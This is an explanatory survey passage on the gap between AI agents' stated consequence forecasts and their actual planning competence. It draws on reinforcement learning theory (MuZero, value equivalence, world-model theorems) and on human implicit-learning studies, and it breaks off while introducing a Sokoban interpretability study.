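# Stated Forecasts and Planning Competence in AI Agents

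## What is a consequence forecast, and how does it differ from planning competence?

An AI agent is a system that chooses one or more actions in an environment to pursue a goal. Many current agents run on a language model, so researchers can ask them what an action will lead to and separately watch what they do. A consequence forecast is an agent's stated prediction, usually a probability, of what will happen if it takes a given action. Planning competence is the ability to choose actions that achieve a goal over several steps, and researchers measure it by results, regardless of what the agent says. AI agents are sometimes good at one and poor at the other, even though a person who plans well can usually say what they expect to happen.

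In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters, with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal behind the door. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and chose one of four moves. A move into a wall left it where it was. In separate queries, the researchers showed the model the same grid and asked it questions, including whether a given move would hit a wall. They looked at three decisions in which the model had walked into a wall. In these queries, it correctly reported each time that the direction was blocked.

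These three cases were picked because the agent failed in them, so they can't show how often this happens. The model also answered the question and chose the move in separate runs, so the question may have drawn out information that played no part in the move. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) likewise keeps belief and action in separate contexts. Still, the model answered about 94% of the questions about adjacent walls correctly over 33 grid positions that the researchers collected to study failures.

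A developer or regulator could use a forecasting test to decide whether a system is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, since questions are easier to write and grade than long tasks in a realistic environment. This would work only if forecasting scores track what the system can bring about, because an agent that forecasts badly but acts effectively would score too low to trigger the safeguards.

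### Policies, world models and plans

A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. A world model is anything, inside or outside the agent, that predicts the environment's next state from the current state and an action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) represents the policy as a function from states to actions, and the environment's dynamics, which a world model estimates, as a function from a state and an action to the next state. In the grid, "the cell to the left is a wall, so moving left changes nothing" is a prediction of the world model, and "go up" is an output of the policy.

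One neural network can both predict outcomes and choose actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models for robots and other physical systems, distinguishes predictive models from policies by what they output and how a system uses that output, regardless of architecture. It adds that a policy that maps observations directly to actions doesn't have to predict anything explicitly.

An agent can write a sensible plan without forecasting its consequences. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, give the example of a household robot that plans to open a window to let out smoke but fails to foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. Planning competence covers a whole course of action, so a single good choice does not establish it. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests whether models can track beliefs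 and use them. Given the correct beliefs, a 9-billion-parameter model made the right choice at 216 of 218 isolated decision points but succeeded in 1 of 40 episodes of the full task.

### Three things a forecast can be about

Most public tests of forecasting by language models concern world events. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, collected 1,367 events from prediction markets, such as who would win a basketball championship, and asked models for probabilities before the results were known. The models' actions don't affect the results, so a good score reflects knowledge, reading of the news and a sense of how often such events happen.

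A consequence forecast is about a specified action, so unlike an event forecast, it has to distinguish observing the action from performing it, since the two support different predictions. Seeing an engineer restart a server is a reason to think it had failed, but restarting a healthy server does not mean it had failed. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) handles this by having the forecasting model predict the next state as if nobody acted, then overwriting the variables that the action sets. The model continues the prediction from there. A planner that uses this procedure simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps, discards any whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, and picks the one with the best predicted result. If no candidates remain, it defers.

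Self-prediction, a model's forecast of its own future behaviour or success, does not fix the action in advance. The answer to "Will you finish this task?" depends on the environment and on the agent's policy, including mistakes it has yet to make. High scores on self-prediction can mislead, because a predictor can score well just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that an agent's outcome depends on both the task and the particular run. It cites a predictor that used only fixed properties of software-repair tasks, available before any run began, and reached an AUROC of 0.841. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random success above a random failure; guessing gives 0.5.) Such a predictor cannot tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

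### Acting from a model and acting from habit

An agent can choose well without consulting a forecast. Psychologists had this idea before computer scientists expressed it mathematically. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) connects the two main kinds of learned control with Edward Thorndike's law of effect and Edward Tolman's cognitive maps. Under the law of effect, an animal repeats actions that were followed by reward, while an animal with a cognitive map has learned the layout of its surroundings and can work out a route.

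In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, the corresponding terms are model-free and model-based control. A typical model-free agent stores a number for each action in each situation. After every attempt, it moves the number a little towards the reward it received, and when the situation recurs, it takes the action with the highest number. It stores no description of what the action does to the world. A model-based agent estimates how actions change the world, works out where each action would probably lead, and compares the values of the resulting situations. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that a model is appealing because real trials wear out a robot's joints, while simulated trials use few resources.

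Both kinds of agent will press a lever that delivers food, so ordinary behaviour often doesn't show which kind an agent is. Experimenters tell them apart using outcome devaluation, which *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes as a test of sensitivity to the outcome's current value. They train an animal to press the lever, then make the food worthless to it, for instance by feeding it until it is full, and see whether it presses again. An animal that looks ahead to the food stops, while one that relies on stored values keeps pressing until new experience lowers those values.

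The two-step task applies similar logic to a pair of linked choices. Each first choice usually leads to one of two second stages and occasionally to the other. If a reward follows an unusual transition, model-free control repeats the first choice because reward followed it, whereas model-based control switches to the choice that normally leads to the rewarded stage. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reports that an artificial agent with two networks showed both patterns side by side under some settings, although nobody had built the division in. Disabling one network shifted the agent's behaviour away from the model-based pattern.

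Researchers still dispute what a habit is. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) contrasts the stored-value account with one in which a habit is just an association between a context and a behaviour, strengthened by repetition. On either account, a habit contains no prediction of the next state, and so no consequence forecast to report. This is harder to see in language model agents because they can usually answer anyway when asked what an action will do. Training on text may teach a model to describe what a move would do, while training on rewards shapes the move itself, and the description and the move need not come from the same computation.

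### Two forecasters and two actions

Probability forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, 2026). Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The regret of a choice is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action chosen. Okcu and colleagues compute regret from values that they infer from the agent's own behaviour, but a researcher who knows the true chances of success can get the values directly from them.

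Suppose an action succeeds with true probability p and a forecaster states q. The squared error is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. The average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives it as the expected score of a forecaster who states the true probability. The term (q − p)² is the excess error that comes from the forecaster.

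An agent now chooses between action X, which truly succeeds with probability 0.30, and action Y, which truly succeeds with probability 0.25. A success is worth 1. Forecaster A gives X a probability of 0.90 and Y 0.80. Forecaster B gives them 0.27 and 0.28. Forecaster C, added for comparison, gives both 0.275. Each forecaster makes the forecast-implied choice, which is the action it rates most likely to succeed.

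| Forecaster | X (true 0.30) | Y (true 0.25) | Average excess error | Expected Brier score | Choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.331 | 0.530 | X | 0 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.0009 | 0.200 | Y | 0.05 |
| C | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.0006 | 0.199 | coin toss | 0.025 on average |

A's excess error is (0.60² + 0.55²) / 2, or about 0.33, and A would score far better by answering 50% to everything. B's is 0.03² for each action, or 0.0009. Yet A picks the better action and B does not, because the choice depends only on which forecast is higher. A overrates both actions by similar amounts, so its errors nearly cancel in the comparison. B's errors are in opposite directions, so they add up to 0.06, which is more than the true gap of 0.05.

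If a tester tries both actions equally often, 27.5% of attempts succeed, so C is perfectly calibrated and has the lowest expected Brier score in the table, even though its forecasts don't help in choosing between the actions. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) expresses the Brier score as the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The refinement term measures how much outcomes vary among cases that received the same forecast. C's calibration term is zero, so its whole score is refinement.

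None of this makes A a good forecaster, or even a competent chooser, since guessing gets the order of two actions right half the time. Adding the option of a certain payment of 0.50 reverses the result. A still picks X, worth 0.30, and gives up 0.20, while B correctly takes the payment. In a choice between X and a certain payment, A chooses wrongly for every payment between 0.30 and 0.90, and B only for payments between 0.27 and 0.30. Averaging the regret over all payments from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the excess error for X, which is 0.36 for A and 0.0009 for B.

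*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) presents the Brier score as regret averaged evenly over decision thresholds. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) credits Mark Schervish with a more general result from 1989, that any proper scoring rule (one that gives forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs) corresponds to a mix of yes-or-no decisions a person might face. But an agent faces particular decisions. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) observes that the Brier score gives a 90% threshold the same weight as a 5% threshold, even for someone who uses only one of them.

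In a related result, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that optimising forecasts for one scoring rule cannot guarantee low regret for everyone who might act on them. Good calibration does guarantee this over a long run, but only relative to a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, as C does, and C cannot tell X from Y. Small forecast errors do limit the regret of someone who follows the forecasts, so B's mistake could not have caused much regret. This limit did not guarantee A's success.

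### Four combinations

Forecasting and acting can each be good or bad, and published cases exist for all four pairings.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how environments respond, and it includes a case where both the forecast and the plan were good. The agent had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. In its reasoning, it predicted that changing the routing table alone would not help, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it consults the routing table. It changed the settings for accepted recipients instead. Before the training, the model had made the wrong prediction about the same error. This is a single, selected example, but in it the forecast visibly shaped the agent's decision.

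The wall cases and B's choice both show good forecasts paired with bad action. Qian and colleagues found the same pairing when the forecasts came from outside the agent. They gave models an exact copy of the environment to try out moves in, and on the agent tasks most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy than without it. The agents often didn't use the copy, so part of the failure was not asking for the forecast.

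Agent A forecasts badly but acts adequately, as does any agent running on a well-trained habit. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), the accuracy of an agent's next-state predictions levelled off near 44% during training while its task success kept rising. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found that training on wrong observations sharply reduced prediction accuracy but barely changed task success.

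*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) documents failures at both forecasting and planning, using a test inside business software with thousands of hidden rules. For example, an agent assigns a laptop to an employee and receives a success message. A hidden rule then lowers the employee's security clearance because they now hold too many assets, and another removes equipment that the lower clearance no longer permits. Four leading models of late 2025 scored below 30% at predicting such database changes. When they saw only the ordinary success messages, they completed between 2% and 8% of tasks without breaking a constraint. Showing them the actual database changes after each action raised that to between 14% and 30%. Missing information about consequences was therefore part of the problem, but most attempts failed even when the models had that information.

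How often each pairing of forecast and choice occurs depends heavily on the task and on what counts as a good forecast. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* allows a count for one model, Google's Gemini, if its beliefs about the current state are treated as forecasts. Gemini had every belief right at 203 of 218 decision points, and chose correctly at 177 of them and wrongly at 26. At the other 15, it had at least one belief wrong, and chose correctly at 11 and wrongly at 4. Those 11 correct choices are weaker evidence of choosing well on bad information than they look, because a decision may depend on only one belief, and that belief may have been correct.

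## Does acting well require a model that predicts?

An agent making a single choice only needs to rank its actions correctly, as forecaster A illustrated. A ranking contains much less information than a forecast of what each action will do.

Planning several steps ahead requires value estimates that are right relative to each other across situations, not just a ranking of actions within each one. Suppose a robot must enter one of two rooms and already knows the best action in each. To choose a room, it has to compare the values of those two actions, but its estimates don't have to describe what it will see in either room.

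### Models that leave out most of the world

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much a model can leave out before it harms planning. They start from the Bellman update, a calculation that takes a provisional estimate v of how good each state is and revises it by looking one step ahead. For a policy π in state s, the revised value is

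T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Here A is the action the policy picks, r(s, A) is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. A model is value equivalent to the true environment, for chosen sets of policies and value functions, if both give the same update for every policy and value function in those sets.

The model's predictions of the next state matter here only through v(S′). If every value function in the set gives two states the same value, the model can confuse those states without affecting any update. In a driving game, for example, it could predict every cloud incorrectly. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes the ability to ignore details irrelevant to the task as an advantage of such models.

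The more policies and value functions a model must give correct updates for, the less it can leave out about the environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains. For example, a transition model of an environment with ten states and four actions has 360 free parameters. By their formula, matching the true updates for four independent policies and five independent value functions leaves at most 200 free, and matching them for the same policies and ten independent value functions leaves none.

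They also prove that the model that predicts best can be the wrong one to plan with. Designers often fit a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the one that makes the observed transitions most probable. When the agent can represent only simple models, this method may not choose a value-equivalent model even if one is available.

MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2020, learns a model like this. It matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero searched using the real rules of the game and MuZero searches using its learned model. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's three functions. The first turns the current state into a list of numbers, called a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state and the reward. The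 third takes a latent state and outputs its value and a probability for each action, known as the policy prior. To choose a move, MuZero follows many action sequences through the model, guided by the policy prior, and favours the move that began the most sequences.

During training, MuZero runs its model forward for a few steps along the actions of a real game. It then adjusts all parts of the model together so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match later rewards plus the search's estimate, and the predicted action probabilities match how often the search tried each action. MuZero therefore predicts how well it will do and what it will play, but it isn't trained to reproduce the next board or screen and has no output for doing so.

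He and colleagues tested how far such a model can be trusted. They trained 20 to 30 agents for each of three games without randomness: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and Atari Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the game actually gave. The error was close to zero for short stretches of the agent's own play, but it grew as sequences became longer or less likely under the agent's policy. In the pole and spacecraft games, models saved early in training made large errors about the policies the same agents followed later.

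The researchers next replaced the policy prior with one that gave every action equal probability. They also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself. Search then failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout, and in the pole game it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. When they restored the original policy prior, planning did better than the prior alone in the pole and spacecraft games, but not in Breakout. The prior had kept the search among actions for which the model was fairly accurate.

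MuZero's good play is therefore poor evidence that its model is accurate in general. The model could be badly wrong about an unusual action without hurting MuZero's ordinary play, because MuZero rarely takes such actions. The games were small, and He and colleagues caution against extending the result directly to other methods, including those that add training objectives to MuZero's.

### Better predictions without better actions

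The more common way to build a model-based agent is to train a model to predict the next state and then have a planner use it to earn reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out that this optimises prediction in the hope of improving reward, a problem they call objective mismatch. They collected 1,000 models of a pole-balancing task and 2,400 of a simulated running animal called the half-cheetah. For each model, they compared its log-likelihood, a measure of how probable it made the transitions that occurred, with the reward a planner earned using it. On data from expert runs, planners tended to earn more with models that predicted better. On data that covered the whole range of states, the researchers found no clear trend.

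The researchers also damaged a model on purpose. They searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the planner's reward on the pole task without making the model's predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly. The movements planned with the original and altered models looked alike except for a spike at one time step. A good average prediction score therefore cannot rule out such failures, though the experiment doesn't show how often they arise without a deliberate search.

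One cause is that ordinary measures of prediction error include details that don't matter for the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of an image-prediction model with too little capacity to get everything right. The model can reduce its error most by predicting the background, and so miss a small moving object that matters for control.

Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to transitions near the best course of action. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best course beforehand. Training only on transitions very close to that course made performance worse, because the model had too little data on what happens when the agent strays from it. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues instead train the model and the policy on a single objective in *Mismatched No More* (2021), so that improving either one raises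 the guaranteed minimum expected reward.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) classifies remedies for objective mismatch, but still describes predictive accuracy as often uncorrelated with the quality of actions. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) considers the mismatch often acceptable for an agent with one task, but critical when the environment changes, because the agent then needs an accurate model of situations it has rarely met.

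### How accurate forecasts limit regret

Accurate forecasts do help an agent choose if they are about the right quantity and cover every action. Let V(a) be the true value of action a and F(a) the agent's forecast of that value, and suppose that every forecast is within e of the truth. Call the best action b and the chosen action c. An agent that picks the highest forecast has F(c) ≥ F(b), so

V(b) ≤ F(b) + e ≤ F(c) + e ≤ V(c) + 2e.

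The regret, V(b) − V(c), is therefore at most 2e. It reaches 2e only if the agent underrates the best action by e and overrates the chosen one by e. For forecaster B, whose errors were 0.03, the limit is 0.06. For forecaster A, whose errors reached 0.60, it is 1.20, which is more than an agent could lose when a success is worth 1.

The condition applies to each action separately, whereas a Brier score is an average. An agent with 100 possible actions would have an average excess error of 0.0025 if every forecast were off by 0.05. It would have the same average if 99 forecasts were exactly right and one were off by 0.50. If that one is an overestimate, the agent may well choose that action, because picking the highest forecast tends to favor actions the agent overrates.

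When an agent's forecasts look accurate to within e and its regret is still larger than 2e, at least one of the following must be true:

- The agent does not use its forecasts, and picks an action other than the one they rate highest. The language model that reported a wall and then walked into it may be an example.
- The forecasts are accurate only for actions that the agent usually takes. A test drawn from its normal behaviour then shows a small e, while the error for untried actions is large, as it was for MuZero's model.
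- The agent leaves good actions out of consideration. Its regret compared with the actions it did consider is still at most 2e, but the best action may not have been among them.
- Errors compound over many steps. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each of which truly succeeds with probability 0.95, and the agent forecasts 0.97 for each. The whole plan succeeds with probability 0.36, but the agent's forecasts imply 0.54. An error of 0.02 per step has become an error of 0.19 in the quantity that decides the choice.

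### What success at many goals implies

The 2e limit does not show what good choices imply about forecasts. MuZero suggests that good choices in one game imply rather little about them, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that good choices across many goals imply a lot. By "world model" they mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. This is narrower than much current usage, since researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026).

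The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as input. Its policy is deterministic, so it always responds in the same way to the same goal and history. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

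An observer can then work out transition probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot cannot change the door's chance of opening, so its only real decision is which button to press.

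If k is 2, the door opens at most k times with probability 0.38, and a perfect robot presses red. If k is 3, the probability is 0.65, and it presses green. The observer raises k from 0, sees the robot switch to green at 3 and estimates the door's probability as 0.3. The estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give estimates between 0.2 and 0.4.

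Repeating this for every state, action and outcome yields a full transition model. If the true probability is p and the estimate is p̂, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The ten-push goal has depth 21, with one subgoal for the button and two for each push (reaching the door and pushing it, then getting the required result). The formula gives these limits for a door with p = 0.3:

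| Goal depth n | Pushes | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 20 | 0.102 | 0.145 | 0.324 |
| 401 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.102 |
| 4,001 | 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Making the goals about a hundred times deeper cuts the error limit to a tenth. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still encode an accurate model if it does so on very deep goals. For small δ and large n, Richens and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

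The limit is much weaker for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 41 has an error limit of 0.007, seven times the probability. So an agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions without having learned anything about an unlikely outcome, even if that outcome would be a disaster.

The theorem depends heavily on the kind of goal it uses. Choosing a button amounts to betting on how often a door will open, so an agent that succeeds at all such goals must be good at betting on every transition in its environment. An agent could be excellent at getting through doors without ever facing such a bet. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small number of these goals, about as many as the goal depth, and that other sets of tasks probably suffice, though they leave identifying those sets to future work.

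*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses simpler goals. In the original proof, a goal with ten pushes combines 1,024 acceptable sequences of openings and failures. Each of Cifuentes's goals combines only two sequences, such as "the door opens r times in a row, or it stays shut s times in a row". With these goals, the error for a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. The goals are closer to ordinary instructions, although they are still bets on outcomes.

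Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, again provided that their failure rate is below one half. An agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, yet an observer can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

A further extension covers agents that cannot see the full state. It holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. It holds because the goals refer to the real states, and after the first button the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to meet the requirements. The agent may not be able to tell when it has reached a goal. The result may fail if delay is penalized, and an agent whose goals concern only its own observations does not need to know the underlying world.

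Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then recovered a model from each agent's choices. The average error was 0.171 for the least trained agents at depth 10, and 0.031 for the most trained agents at depth 200 and beyond. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, which the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that a model known to exist can be recovered from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether agents built without an explicit model acquire one.

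The theorem has an exception for myopic agents, which pursue only the result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices put no limits on any transition probability. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever those effects are, so any record of optimal choices is consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. A myopic agent needs to know which action is best for each immediate target, and an observer can learn only that from its behaviour.

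### The good regulator theorem

The claim that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, and Conant and Ashby measure its success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. According to the summary in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), if a regulator minimises this entropy and is as simple as possible, its response is a fixed function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model of the system.

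Critics object to the words "every" and "model". *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and notes that John Baez and John Wentworth had criticised the theorem earlier in blog posts. Richens and colleagues object that the function from the system's state to the regulator's response may be constant. If a server room always needs its cooling at full power, the best regulator is a machine permanently set to full power. Its response is a constant function of the room's state, so nobody could learn anything about the room from it.

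*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* gives a new version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator. It covers cases like the cooling machine by allowing trivial models, so a regulator can have a model in this sense without being able to predict anything. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires much more of the agent, which must succeed at a wide range of deep goals. It shows that such an agent has a model that predicts the next state with a known limit on the error.

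### Recovering a model from behaviour

Even this stronger result does not show that an agent can state what it has learned. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They make no claim that the agent plans with it, or about what the agent knows. In the door example, the observer writes down the number 0.3 after watching the robot make a series of choices. The robot never produces that number, and may have no output except pressing buttons and pushing doors.

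A language model agent can state a probability when asked, but the theorem does not connect that answer to the probability its choices imply. The agent could press the right button for every k and still answer 0.6 when asked how likely the door is to open. An agent may also know its environment well but plan badly, in which case the procedure can miss knowledge that researchers might find by examining the agent's internal activations.

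Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers an agent's beliefs, including mistaken ones. It assumes that the agent has a model and makes choices that are close to optimal according to that model. Under that assumption, the same series of choices yields the probability the agent acts on, which a researcher can compare with the probability the agent states.

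## Can a system plan without being able to say what will happen?

Psychologists have long compared how well people control a system with how well they describe it. Berry and Broadbent's *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984) reports three experiments of this kind. In the best-known task, participants manage a simulated sugar factory. On each turn they choose how many workers to employ, trying to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there, without being told how output depends on the workforce.

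If P is the last output in thousands of tons and W is the number of workers in hundreds, the next output is

P′ = 2W − P + e,

where e is −1, 0 or 1 at random. The minus sign makes the factory awkward to run. The factory starts at 6,000 tons in the version that *Applying Mathematical Optimization Methods to an ACT-R Instance-Based Learning Model* sets out. A manager who hires 900 workers and leaves the number alone will see output jump to about 12,000 tons, fall back to about 6,000 and then jump again. A better rule is to set W halfway between P and 9, which at the start means 700 or 800 workers. Experimenters usually count any output within 1,000 tons of the target as a success, according to *Studying Different Tasks of Implicit Learning across Multiple Test Sessions*, and they test conscious knowledge with open questions or multiple-choice predictions. Some of the questions therefore ask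 for consequence forecasts.

Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants better at controlling the system but no better at answering questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. Talking through decisions without the instruction improved neither.

One explanation, described in *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control*, is that participants store particular cases, such as how many workers to hire at a certain output, and reuse the successful ones in similar situations. In this account, most participants controlled the factory better than chance without forming any description of how it worked. This resembles the model-free control discussed in the first section. But someone who remembers that 800 workers once raised output from 6,000 to 10,000 tons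 could still predict that one case correctly, so their score on the questionnaire depends on which cases it covers.

The choice of cases may also explain why good controllers sometimes answered fewer questions correctly than bad ones. Good controllers keep output close to the target, so they see the factory in fewer states than bad controllers do. Later experiments supported this explanation. Participants who controlled the factory well had seen fewer kinds of change in output, and those who had seen more kinds could answer more questions. A forecasting test for AI agents could likewise give competent agents lower scores if it drew its questions evenly from all possible situations.

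Berry and Broadbent reported in 1988 that the gap between control and description also depends on how noticeable the link is between a decision and its result. When the link is obvious, people who control the system well can usually describe it too.

### Catching a ball without predicting its flight

In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?*, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) found that a simple rule accounts for how fielders run to catch a high ball, without a forecast of where it will land. They filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at a speed that kept the tangent of their angle of gaze rising at a constant rate.

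Some geometry shows why this works. Ignore air resistance, and let the ball have constant horizontal speed u and total flight time T. At time t its height is (g/2)t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing place is u(T − t). For someone standing at the landing place, the tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by this distance:

tan α = (g/2)t(T − t) / [u(T − t)] = gt / (2u).

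Without air resistance, the tangent of the angle at which a fielder looks up at a fly ball rises at a constant rate if the fielder is standing where the ball will land. It rises faster and faster if the fielder is too close to the batter, and more and more slowly if the fielder is too far back. A fielder can therefore reach the ball by running back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows. McLeod and Dienes point out that this rule works even with air resistance, and that it does not tell the fielder where or when the ball will land.

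Dennis Shaffer and Michael McBeath (2005), in *Naive Beliefs in Baseball*, found that observers placed the highest point of a ball's flight much too late. This may be because the fielder's gaze is still rising when the ball reaches its true highest point. The ball is then halfway through its flight, and the tangent of the gaze angle is only half of what it will be at the catch. A questionnaire about the highest point or the landing place would underestimate the skill of a fielder who catches almost everything.

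### When the question is at fault

Critics objected that many of these experiments used poor tests of what people could report. David Shanks and Mark St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems*, set two conditions for claiming that someone has learned without awareness. The test must cover the information that actually improved the person's performance, and it must be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that the person consciously knows. They concluded that few experiments met both conditions.

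In the sugar factory, a participant who had memorized twenty useful cases might fail to state the equation because they had never used it. *Synthetic grammar learning* makes the same point about a task in which people learn to recognize letter strings that follow hidden rules. It argues that researchers should first establish which knowledge people use. People might be unaware of the rules but fully aware of the letter fragments that guide their answers.

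A gambling experiment shows how much the wording of a question can matter. In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara and colleagues asked people to draw cards from four decks. Two decks gave large wins but lost money overall, and the other two made money. Participants began to favour the profitable decks before they could explain the game in response to broad questions, such as what they knew about what was going on.

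In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game and asked participants detailed questions about each deck, including how much it would win or lose on average. When participants chose well, their answers nearly always showed that they knew enough about the decks to justify the choice. The earlier gap between what participants chose and what they seemed to know had come largely from vague questions.

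The objection does not explain every case. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, describes an experiment in which people judged whether new letter strings followed hidden rules. When they said they were literally guessing, they were still right 65% of the time. A better questionnaire about the rules would not remove this kind of gap between what people knew and what they said they knew, because the experimenters asked people whether they knew anything, not what the rules were. The sample was very small.

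If an AI agent gives a wrong forecast or none at all, the tester may have chosen the question poorly. For example, an agent that cannot state a general rule might still correctly predict the result of the next move.

Philosophers have debated a related question, whether knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, denied it. He argued that if acting intelligently always required first consulting a truth about how to act, then consulting that truth, which can also be done well or badly, would require consulting another truth, and so on without end. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, replied that people can use what they know without a separate act of consulting it, as when someone who knows that turning a knob opens a door simply turns it. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing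 that a certain way of riding is a way to ride one. But they add that the rider must grasp this way in a practical manner, which does not imply being able to explain it in words. Both views therefore allow that a skilled agent may fail a verbal test.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers have to infer a person's plan from behaviour and answers, but with a neural network they can also read its internal activity and change it to see what happens.

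Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent that plays well without a built-in world model and plays better with extra time to compute. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside an agent of this type. The agent's network has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board and updates them three times before each move.

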